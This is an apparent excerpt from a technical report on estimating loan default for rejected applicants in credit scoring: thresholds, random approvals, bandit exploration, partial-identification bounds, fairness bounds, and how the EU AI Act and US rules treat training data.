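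With a hard cut-off at 20% predicted risk, applicants at 19.9% and 20.1% are practically the same, but only the first gets a loan. Researchers often measure what a treatment does by comparing people just on either side of such a threshold. A lender cannot make that comparison for default, because rejected applicants have no loan to repay, but it can look at the accepted loans near the cut-off. If loans with predicted risks of 18% to 20% default at 14%, applicants just beyond the cut-off would probably default at a rate only slightly higher than that, which would make the cut-off too strict.

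When a decision depends on several characteristics, there is no single margin. In *Algorithm as Experiment*, Narita and Yata (2021) give a general way to find the people whose treatment an algorithm decided almost by accident. Their method averages the algorithm's decisions over a tiny ball around a person's characteristics, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0. As the ball shrinks, this average tends to 1 for people well inside the accepted region, 0 for people well inside the rejected region, and one half for people on a straight stretch of the boundary. If a lender rejects only applicants with both a low income and a short time in their job, the average is three quarters for someone exactly at the corner, because one quarter of the ball lies in the rejected region. An analyst can estimate the average for any algorithm by rerunning it on slightly altered copies of each person's data.

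Narita and Yata applied this to US hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government distributed more than $10 billion in relief using a rule with thresholds for the share of poor patients, unpaid care per bed and profit margin. Narita and Yata compared hospitals near these thresholds and found that the money had little effect on their COVID-19 activity. The design suits that question because hospitals reported their activity whether or not they received money.

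When a threshold separates two offers instead of acceptance from rejection, lenders can get outcomes on both sides of it. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2018), in *Do Banks Pass Through Credit Expansions to Consumers Who Want to Borrow?*, found 743 credit-score cut-offs at which US credit card issuers raised the credit limit. Among people with scores of 660 or below, each extra dollar of limit raised total unsecured borrowing by 59 cents after a year. Designs like this can separate the effect of the offer from the risk of the person, which a lender that sets prices by score otherwise cannot do.

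All of this information is local, so an estimate at the cut-off does not show how people with predicted risks of 40% would repay. The estimate also relies on continuity at the cut-off, which fails if something else, such as the interest rate, changes at the same score.

### When the cut-off moves

Moving the cut-off gives a lender repayment outcomes for a wider range of predicted risk. Suppose a lender accepts applicants with a predicted risk of up to 20% in the first half of the year and up to 15% in the second. If the applicants in the two halves are alike, the first-half loans with a predicted risk between 15% and 20% show how the rejected second-half applicants in that range would have repaid.

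Lenders usually tighten because they expect trouble, so the date often affects repayment as well as acceptance. The lender can partly check this using people with predicted risks below 15%, whom it accepted in both halves. If their default rate rose from 6% to 9%, conditions worsened, and the strip's first-half default rate is probably too low for the second half. Changes made for reasons unrelated to applicants, such as a lender running out of funds for a month, are more useful. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull suggest that sudden policy or price changes could replace judges as the source of variation in their method.

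Retraining a model also changes which applicants it accepts. A lender that keeps its old models can rerun them all on every application and list the applicants whom some versions accept and others reject. Loans made under one version provide evidence about another version's rejections only for these applicants.

### Approving some rejected applicants by lot

With random approvals, the lender randomly approves some applicants whom its rule rejects, so it does not have to rely on variation that happened to arise in past decisions. Because the lender sets, and so knows, each applicant's chance of approval, the outcomes are missing at random (MAR) by design, and there is overlap wherever that chance is above zero.

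A lender that approves some applicants beyond the cut-off at random need not give them all the same chance. Suppose a loan earns $100 if repaid and loses $400 otherwise. The lender gives applicants near the cut-off a higher chance of approval, because they are more likely to repay and so lose it less money on average.

| | Near the cut-off | Further away | Furthest away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the rule | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
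| True default rate | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of approval | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Approved by lot | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Defaults | 50 | 40 | 12 |
| Weight per loan | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Expected loss | $5,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |

The 320 loans include 102 defaults, a rate of 32%, which is too low because people near the cut-off are overrepresented. Weighting each loan by 1 divided by its chance of approval gives 500 + 800 + 600 = 1,900 defaults among 5,000 people, or 38%, which is the true rate. The test costs $19,000. Approving 6.4% of everyone at random would also produce 320 loans, but it would cost $28,800 because more of them would go to the riskiest people. The cheaper design is less precise. Its standard error for the overall rate is about 3.2 percentage points instead of 2.6, because only 20 loans represent the 1,000 riskiest applicants.

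Approving no one in that last group would save $4,000, but the lender would then have no repayment outcomes for a fifth of the people it rejects.

Payment companies can use the same design on blocked transactions, as Michael Manapat of Stripe described in a 2015 talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*. The company lets through a few of the payments its fraud model would block, with a probability that falls as the fraud score rises, and weights each by one over that probability.

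The lender has to store the chance of approval at the time of the decision, the model version, the loan terms and whether the approval was random. It should give randomly approved borrowers the terms it would offer if it lowered its cut-off, since a different price could change who repays. A computer has to make the random selection, because if a loan officer can reject a selected applicant who makes a bad impression, approval again depends on unrecorded information.

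A simulation of debt collection shows how much it matters to flag random decisions. Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *JUBILEE*, simulated a lender that chooses whether to contact late payers by message, phone or visit, and what discount to offer. Facts missing from the records, such as how hard a borrower is to reach, affected both the choice of contact and the chance of payment. Standard methods applied to the ordinary records underestimated the value of visiting borrowers by about a fifth. Several of these methods gave similar estimates, so their agreement was no sign that they were right. The simulated lender also made 8% of its decisions at random and flagged them. Estimates from those decisions alone avoided the large error, but their intervals were about three times as wide, too wide to settle which policy was best. One reason is that the random decisions were spread over 44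 combinations of contact and discount. A lender that randomises price and amount as well as approval will also have fewer random decisions for each combination.

Some papers use "exploration" for methods that produce no new outcomes. In *Exploration-Exploitation for Reject Inference*, Ding and Sykes (2026) propose choosing rejected applicants on whom several models disagree, assigning them outcomes predicted by a model, and adding them to the training data. The choice of applicants may be good, but nobody lends to them, so a model still supplies their labels, as in other reject inference.

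### When a test pays for itself

In the retraining example, the lender ended up rejecting all 400 low-income applicants in every round because that band has a 25% default rate. Suppose it approves a random quarter of them in each of three rounds. It makes 300 loans, 75 of which default, and loses $7,500.

If the lender records nothing new about the borrowers it accepted by lottery, it learns only that its rule was right. If it also asks about their employers, it might find that the 150 with a steady employer default at 10% and earn it $7,500, while the 150 without one default at 40% and lose it $15,000. It could then accept the 200 steadily employed applicants in each later round and earn $10,000 a round, which would repay the cost of the test in the first of those rounds.

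A test can also make money without new characteristics if the rule might be out of date. Suppose the band's default rate may have fallen to 12%, and that lending to the whole band at that rate would earn $16,000 a round. If the rate has fallen, the 300 test loans earn $12,000 and the next five rounds earn $80,000. If it is still 25%, the test loses $7,500. The test is worth running if the lender thinks there is more than about a 7.5% chance that its rule is wrong.

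The right share to approve at random, 2% to 5% in Scarone and Baeza-Yates's experiments, therefore depends on these stakes and on the lender's size. It also depends on time, because outcomes take a year or more to appear and conditions change meanwhile, so a small continuous lottery is safer than a single large one.

### Bandit methods for the bank loan problem

A lender can also adjust the chances of approval as repayments come in, rather than fix them in advance. Computer scientists study such choices as bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which a player has to find the best machine while paying to try each one. Lending is a variant in which the lender learns nothing from rejecting an applicant. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021) call it the bank loan problem in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*.

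One standard answer is optimism, which means judging each kind of applicant by the lowest default rate that is still plausible. Suppose 5 of the first 20 loans to a new kind of applicant default. A lender that breaks even at 20% and goes by the recorded 25% would stop, although about 8% of kinds with a true rate of 12% would start at least this badly. An optimistic lender subtracts 1.64 standard errors from the recorded rate, gets 9%, and continues. If the true rate is 12%, the recorded rate should fall and the lender keeps a profitable group of borrowers. If the true rate is 25%, the optimistic estimate rises to 20% after about 200 loans, and the lender stops at a cost of about $5,000.

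Neural networks do not come with simple standard errors, so Pacchiano and colleagues get optimism from the training data:

1. Add the new applicants to the file of past loans as if they had all repaid.
2. Train a copy of the model on this enlarged file.
3. Accept an applicant if the copy predicts repayment.

A few invented repayments barely change the prediction when the lender's data include many similar loans, but they determine it when the data include none, so the lender accepts people unlike those it has seen. The method did as well as competing ones on three standard data sets. Under certain conditions on the data, its total shortfall against the best possible rule grows only logarithmically with time.

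A lender that does not want to be optimistic about everyone can set a floor below the cut-off, as Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2022) do in *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*. It accepts everyone above the cut-off, some applicants between the two, and nobody below the floor. Both thresholds move as the estimates improve. The floor limits the cost, but a group whose risk the model badly overestimates may lie entirely below it.

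*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) derives the best policy when applicants fall into a limited number of kinds, each with its own acceptance threshold. The threshold is loose at first and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate, because there is less left to learn. Retraining on accepted loans alone does not weigh the cost of learning against its future value, and neither does the approach of Kilbertus and colleagues, which gives every applicant some chance of approval.

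These methods are designed to limit the lender's losses while it learns, and some do so without simple random approvals. An optimistic rule with no randomness gives each applicant an approval probability of either 0 or 1, so the lender cannot weight its loans to estimate how all applicants would repay. A lender that uses such a rule still needs to approve a small random sample of applicants to evaluate it.

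### Who bears the cost

The lender's calculation leaves out the harm to borrowers. The 75 people who default in the test above may face fees, debt collectors and years of damaged credit. Roughly 1,300 of the borrowers whom Monedo approved at random defaulted.

Other people gain, including the 225 of the 300 test borrowers who repay a loan they would not otherwise have received. If the test leads the lender to accept the steadily employed, another 180 people repay such a loan in every later round, while 20 default. Suppose a repaid loan benefits the borrower by B and a default harms the borrower by H. The test loans help borrowers on balance if H is less than 3B, and the later loans do if H is less than 9B. A default on a small loan with modest fees might meet the first condition. A default in which someone loses a car or a home almost certainly would not, and the lender should then keep its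 lottery close to the cut-off or not run it.

Random approvals harm the applicants who default, while the benefit goes to future applicants who resemble those who repaid. This matters most for groups with few past approvals. Raising their chance of random approval is the quickest way to end a wrongful exclusion, but it also means more of their members default during the test.

A lender can reduce the harm by keeping test loans small, but it then learns only how people repay small loans. Promising leniency beforehand would change repayment too. Forgiving the debt after recording the default avoids most of that distortion, as long as borrowers do not come to expect it.

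Approving some rejected applicants at random leaves the others no worse off, since the rule had already rejected them. In bail, however, a defendant released at random may harm someone who had no part in the decision. Courts therefore have a reason to rely on existing disagreement between judges, or to randomise only what the judge sees.

### What automation removes

When one model replaces a group of officers, their disagreement disappears. The resulting consistency stops the lender from learning about the people it rejects, though it is usually seen as a benefit of automation. Bo Cowgill makes this point about hiring in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*. Inconsistent human decisions act somewhat like an experiment in the training data, and an algorithm can remove the humans' bias only if those decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise it repeats or worsens the bias. In Cowgill's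 field experiment with white-collar jobs, candidates chosen with machine learning were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and get an offer. But the algorithm could learn this because the recruiters had been inconsistent, and a later version trained on its own hires would not have inconsistent decisions to learn from.

Letting staff override the model preserves some variation in who is approved. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang study judges who can overrule an algorithm. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed it, apparently because they made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. Most of these overrides are therefore close to random approvals, which makes them poor decisions but fairly good data. A lender that wants such data can get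 them more cheaply by approving some applicants at random with recorded probabilities.

The lender's best opportunity to collect these outcomes comes while officers still make the decisions. It can assign applications to officers at random, record who decided each one, and keep these records after the officers have gone. It can also introduce the model in stages, randomly assigning applications to officers or the model. Once the model makes every decision, the officers' old loans become less representative as the economy changes, and only moved cut-offs and random approvals can supply new outcomes from outside the model.

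## Bounds and disclosure when the missing outcomes cannot be recovered

A lender with a single loan officer, no usable instrument or shadow variable, and no budget for random approvals can still work out which default rates are inconsistent with its records and how much a stated assumption narrows the remaining range.

### The range that the records allow

The economist Charles Manski developed this approach to selected samples in 1989. In the low-income band of the first example, with 26 known defaults and 200 missing outcomes among 400 applicants, it gives the range already mentioned, from 6.5% to 56.5%. In general,

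π(x) p₁(x) ≤ P(Y = 1 | X = x) ≤ π(x) p₁(x) + 1 − π(x).

The width of the range equals the rejection rate, here 50 percentage points. Ten times as many loans would give a more precise estimate of the 13% default rate among accepted applicants but would not narrow the range. Chen and colleagues rederive Manski's result and show that the range is sharp, meaning that every value inside it is consistent with the records, so any narrower range requires an assumption.

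Worst-case bounds are enough to answer some questions. Across all 1,000 applicants, the lender knows of 56 defaults and lacks 200 outcomes, so the overall default rate is between 5.6% and 25.6% (the true rate is 13%). If the officer had accepted 380 of the 400 low-income applicants and 38 had defaulted, the band's default rate would be between 9.5% and 14.5%, and a lender that breaks even at 20% would know that the band was profitable. With half the band rejected, the range includes rates both above and below 20%, so the lender can't tell whether the band is profitable.

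### Limiting how far rejected applicants can differ

One way to narrow the range is to limit how far the default rate of rejected applicants, p₀(x), can differ from that of accepted applicants with the same file, p₁(x). *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) does this by requiring p₀(x) to lie between a lower and an upper multiple of p₁(x). Setting both multipliers to 1 gives the missing at random (MAR) assumption.

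| Rejected applicants default, compared with accepted ones | Default rate of the low-income band |
|---|---|
| Equally often (MAR) | 13% |
| 1 to 1.5 times as often | 13% to 16% |
| 1 to 2 times as often | 13% to 19.5% |
| 1 to 3 times as often | 13% to 26% |
| No limit | 6.5% to 56.5% |

The true rate is 25%, which corresponds to a ratio of 2.85, so a lender that considered a ratio of 2 cautious would report a range that excludes the true rate. Parcelling has the same weakness, and because it uses a single factor and reports one number, it also hides how much the result depends on that factor.

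The lender can also work backwards from its decision. Lending to the whole band breaks even at a 20% default rate, and the band reaches that rate if the rejected applicants default 2.08 times as often as the accepted ones. Rambachan and colleagues call such a value the "breakdown" level. The true ratio is unknown, but people who know the lending process can discuss whether it is likely to exceed 2.08. A higher ratio is plausible if an officer interviews every applicant about work and income, but would be surprising if the lender uses a scorecard that staff rarely override.

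The range of possible default rates usually depends mostly on the assumed limit on how much other applicants differ from borrowers. Rambachan and colleagues apply their method to 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to loans, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. Without a limit, the default rate of all applications could be anything from 0.7% to 67%. If we ignore differences in recorded characteristics and assume that the other applicants would default at least as often as borrowers but at most twice as often, the range shrinks to between 2% and 3.3%.

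A second kind of limit uses a stand-in for the missing outcome, such as default on a different loan. Rambachan and colleagues assume that the stand-in matches the true outcome equally often among accepted and rejected applicants. In the shadow-variable example, predicting default from late phone bills is right for 158 of the 200 accepted borrowers and wrong for the other 21%. Late bills appear for 29% of the rejected applicants. If the prediction is wrong equally often for them, their default rate is within 21 points of 29%, or between 8% and 50%, and the band's rate is between 10.5% and 31.5%. The assumption is false in this example, because the prediction would be wrong for 29% of the rejected applicants. The range is still wide enough to contain the true rate, but a lender could not count on that.

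### How much of a real scorecard survives

Bücker applies a limit of this kind to the German bank's scorecard, which had no usable shadow variable. The limit, ϑ, applies to the bank's acceptance decisions rather than to applicants' default rates. Among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, those who would repay are between e^−ϑ and e^ϑ times as likely to be accepted as those who would default. At ϑ = 0, the outcomes are MAR. At ϑ = 0.5, the largest value Bücker considers, the ratio can reach 1.65.

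The analysis covers the bank's 5,908 existing customers and the nine scorecard coefficients that are statistically significant when the bank uses accepted loans only. It has three steps:

1. For each applicant, use ϑ to find the lowest and highest possible chance of repayment.
2. For each coefficient, choose the values within these ranges that make the coefficient as small as possible when the scorecard is fitted to all applicants, then the values that make it as large as possible.
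3. Add a margin for sampling error at both ends.

The table shows the results. Negative coefficients lower the predicted chance of repayment.

| Characteristic | Coefficient under MAR | Range at ϑ = 0.5 | ϑ at which the 95% confidence set first includes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau class P | −4.05 | −5.31 to −2.78 | None up to 0.5 |
| Self-employed | −2.28 | −3.83 to −0.68 | 0.3 |
| Skilled worker | −1.67 | −2.83 to −0.47 | 0.2 |
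| Credit bureau class K–O | −1.33 | −2.43 to −0.07 | 0.2 |
| Credit bureau class F–J | −0.83 | −1.75 to 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Salaried employee | −1.21 | −2.18 to −0.19 | 0.075 |
| Length of employment | 0.004 | −0.002 to 0.009 | 0 |
| Number of other loans | −0.85 | −2.06 to 0.32 | 0 |
| Age | −0.03 | −0.08 to 0.02 | 0 |

Five of the nine coefficients keep their sign throughout the range at ϑ = 0.5, but only the one for class P, the lowest credit bureau class, does so after allowing for sampling error. The bank can be confident that class P customers repay less often, but much less confident about the rest of its scorecard.

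Three coefficients lose their significance even at ϑ = 0, where the estimates are exactly those of the accepted-only model, because the coefficients now have to describe all the bank's applicants. The bank has less loan data on the kinds of applicants it has rarely accepted, so the standard errors are up to 1.87 times as large. A lender that reports the accepted-only significance levels as if they applied to all applicants overstates what it knows, even if it is right to assume MAR.

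A limit of 0.5 may also be too tight. The loan officer in the first example accepted 58% of the low-income applicants who would repay and 26% of those who would default, a ratio of 2.23, which requires ϑ = 0.8. At ϑ = 0.5, the band's default rate would have to lie between 8% and 20%, which excludes the true 25%. For the German bank, nobody knows the right value. Bücker also cautions that the confidence sets rest on a condition left unverified in the paper, and that their coverage has been checked only in simulations where the true acceptance and repayment probabilities were known.

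### Bounds on a model's accuracy

The missing outcomes make a model's accuracy uncertain too. In the first section, an accepted-only model predicted a 13% default risk for the low-income band and a rival predicted 25%. If the band's true default rate is p, the models' Brier scores are 0.74p + 0.017 and 0.5p + 0.063. With p anywhere from 6.5% to 56.5%, the first model scores between 0.065 and 0.435 and the rival between 0.095 and 0.345. The rival's range lies inside the first model's, but the lender can still compare the two because both scores depend on the same p. The rival is better whenever p is above 19%, that is, when rejected applicants default more than 1.92 times as often as accepted ones.

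Rambachan and colleagues compute such ranges for many measures at once, using flexible models for the parts the data reveal. For the Australian bank, they tested a score trained on funded loans. Its AUC was 0.637 under MAR, but it could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705 if unfunded applicants default up to 1.5 times as often as funded ones with the same characteristics. Its mean squared error was 0.143 under MAR and between 0.138 and 0.182 if they default up to twice as often. These errors are puzzlingly high, because predicting 2% for everyone would give an error of only about 0.02 on loans that default 2% of the time. The evaluation may have used a sample with more defaults, so the widths of the ranges are more informative than the levels.

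They also built a cautious score that predicts the highest default risk the limit allows. With an upper ratio of 2, an applicant with an accepted-only risk of 10% gets a score of 11% if the bank accepts 90% of similar people, but 19% if it accepts 10% of them. If the bank funded only the safest third of applications, switching to this score would change the decision for 10.1% of all applications. The bank can't tell from its data which decisions are better. The cautious score also penalizes applicants for resembling people the lender has seldom accepted, so it would tend to keep those groups out. Valdrighi and colleagues build similar ranges into each new model through worst-case retraining.

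### Bounds on fairness

The bounds on a fairness measure such as equality of opportunity can be wide. In the first example, the lender accepted all 570 high-income applicants who would repay. It also accepted 174 low-income applicants who repaid, and between 0 and 200 of those it rejected would also have repaid, so the acceptance rate for low-income repayers is between 46.5% and 100%. This worst-case range includes equal treatment, but only if every rejected low-income applicant would have defaulted. If rejected applicants default between one and three times as often as accepted ones, the range narrows to 50% to 59%, which contains the true rate of 58%. The gap between the income groups is then at least 41 percentage points.

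At the Australian bank, the score's mean squared error under MAR was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the others. Rambachan and colleagues find that this gap remains at any ratio up to 1.69. Above that, the two ranges overlap, so the data no longer rule out equal errors. By AUC, the score did slightly better for the lower-income group, at 0.616 compared with 0.603 for the higher-income group. Squared error depends on how often a group defaults as well as on how well the score ranks its members, so a lender's conclusion about fairness can depend on the measure it chooses.

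Regulators often need to know whether a better rule exists, as well as how good the current one is. Under US employment law, for example, a selection procedure can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* studies whether a better rule exists without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions in each group and fairness by demographic parity, the difference between the groups' acceptance rates. A rule is on the "frontier" if no other rule improves one of these measures without worsening another.

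The calculation has to use the same missing outcomes for both rules. Suppose two rules both reject the 200 low-income applicants without outcomes, and make 60 and 40 errors on the 200 with outcomes. Each rejected applicant who would have repaid is also an error, so the first rule makes between 60 and 260 errors and the second between 40 and 240. The ranges overlap, but the second rule always makes 20 fewer errors. The paper gives a test for whether any set of missing outcomes would put the current rule on the frontier. If none would, the paper constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This approach usually cannot rank rules that differ mainly in how they treat people without outcomes. The authors have not yet published an application to real data.

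### Replacing the missing variable with another assumption

Two recent proposals aim for more than a wide range, without a conventional instrument or shadow variable. Maity (2025), in *Estimation with missing not at random binary outcomes via exponential tilts*, assumes that accepted applicants can be reweighted to match rejected ones, with weights of the form

exp(α + β′x),

where defaulters and repayers each have their own α and β. The lender knows the characteristics of its rejected applicants, so it looks for the values that make the reweighted accepted applicants have the same mix of characteristics. The weights then determine how many of the rejected would have defaulted. The assumption implies that the log-odds of default differ between rejected and accepted applicants by a weighted sum of the characteristics.

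More than one set of weights can produce the same match. If the characteristics of defaulters and repayers follow bell curves with the same spread, the rejected applicants may form two clusters, and the lender cannot tell which one contains the defaulters. Maity therefore adds a condition on the accepted applicants' log-odds of default, which holds, for instance, if the log-odds follow a quadratic curve. The lender can check for such a curve in its own loans. Curvature thus replaces the excluded variable, as it does in Heckman's model without an instrument. But the lender can't check whether the weights have the assumed form for the unseen outcomes.

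The method adds nothing in the low-income band, where all files are identical, so there is no mix of characteristics to match. Below a hard cut-off, there are no accepted applicants to reweight. Maity tested the method on artificial data and on bird photographs with hidden labels, where it predicted about as well as a gold standard, but did not test it on loans. Bücker still considers it more promising than searching for a shadow variable among characteristics that the lender's score already uses.

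Chen and colleagues still use a shadow variable, but they don't require it to carry enough information to determine the missing outcomes exactly, as a conventional one must. A yes-or-no measurement, for example, can't do that for a customer rating from 1 to 5. Their method instead finds every pattern of missing ratings that fits the data and reports the resulting range of averages. Default has only two values, so any valid shadow variable related to it already gives an exact answer, as the phone bills did. The relaxation therefore matters for outcomes with more values, such as profit bands or the number of missed payments.

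Their sensitivity analysis is also useful for default, because it allows the measurement to be related to acceptance to a limited degree. In the phone-bill example, suppose that among applicants with the same outcome, the odds of rejection for those with late bills, or for those without, can differ from the group's overall odds by a factor of up to 1.25. Even this modest relationship puts the default rate among the rejected anywhere between 21% and 59%, instead of at exactly 37%, and the band's rate between 17% and 36%.

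Chen and colleagues tested their measurements on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com. Human annotators had rated every conversation, and the researchers used language models to simulate which customers would leave a rating. Measurements from prompts that included a customer's persona tended to predict the rating better, but were more likely to reveal who would respond. The best compromise came from asking a neutral auditor factual questions, such as whether the problem was solved. Because the decision to respond was simulated, the test does not show how closely real customers, or loan officers, would satisfy the assumption.

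### What the rules ask of training data

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies as high-risk the systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data for these systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must state their assumptions about what the data represent, and identify gaps and how to address them.

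These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments postpone the requirements for the category that includes credit scoring to December 2, 2027. Systems that follow official technical standards will count as compliant. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then and that the others were still in development. Lenders therefore have no finished standard for judging whether accepted-only data are representative enough.

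A scorecard's intended purpose is to judge everyone who applies, so accepted borrowers alone are a doubtful sample. The lender has the rejected applicants' files and can show exactly how the two groups differ. It can reweight the accepted loans where there is overlap. It can't make the outcomes complete, and filling them in by parcelling would make the file look complete without adding any information. Article 10's wording leaves room for data that are incomplete for good reasons, but regulators and courts will have to decide how much. For the first example's lender, accepted-only data support some statements much better than others:

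| What the lender may want to document | What its data show |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rates by income | 100% and 50% |
| Default rate on loans under the officer's decisions | 7% |
| Default rate of all applicants | 5.6% to 25.6% |
| Acceptance rate of low-income applicants who would repay | 46.5% to 100% |

The Act separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The frontier paper warns that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can mislead regulators, and that the required documents may leave out the outcomes that matter most. A lender could address this objection by reporting the share of applicants without outcomes at each score level, how it made its decisions, the range of accuracy under a stated limit, and the limit at which its conclusion would fail.

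The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency similarly issued guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, in 2011. They asked banks to track and analyse cases where data do not represent their portfolio or have been adjusted by assumption, so that users know the limitations. A parcelling factor is one such adjustment. The guidance called for justification and documentation, which a bank can provide without knowing the missing outcomes.

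Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, allows lenders to use age as a predictive factor only in a statistically sound scoring system. Under the regulation's definition, the system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy people who recently applied for credit, and the lender must revalidate it periodically. The definition permits samples and does not say whether they must include rejected applicants. A lender whose records include both good and bad loans can therefore argue that it complies, even if it revalidates only on accepted loans.
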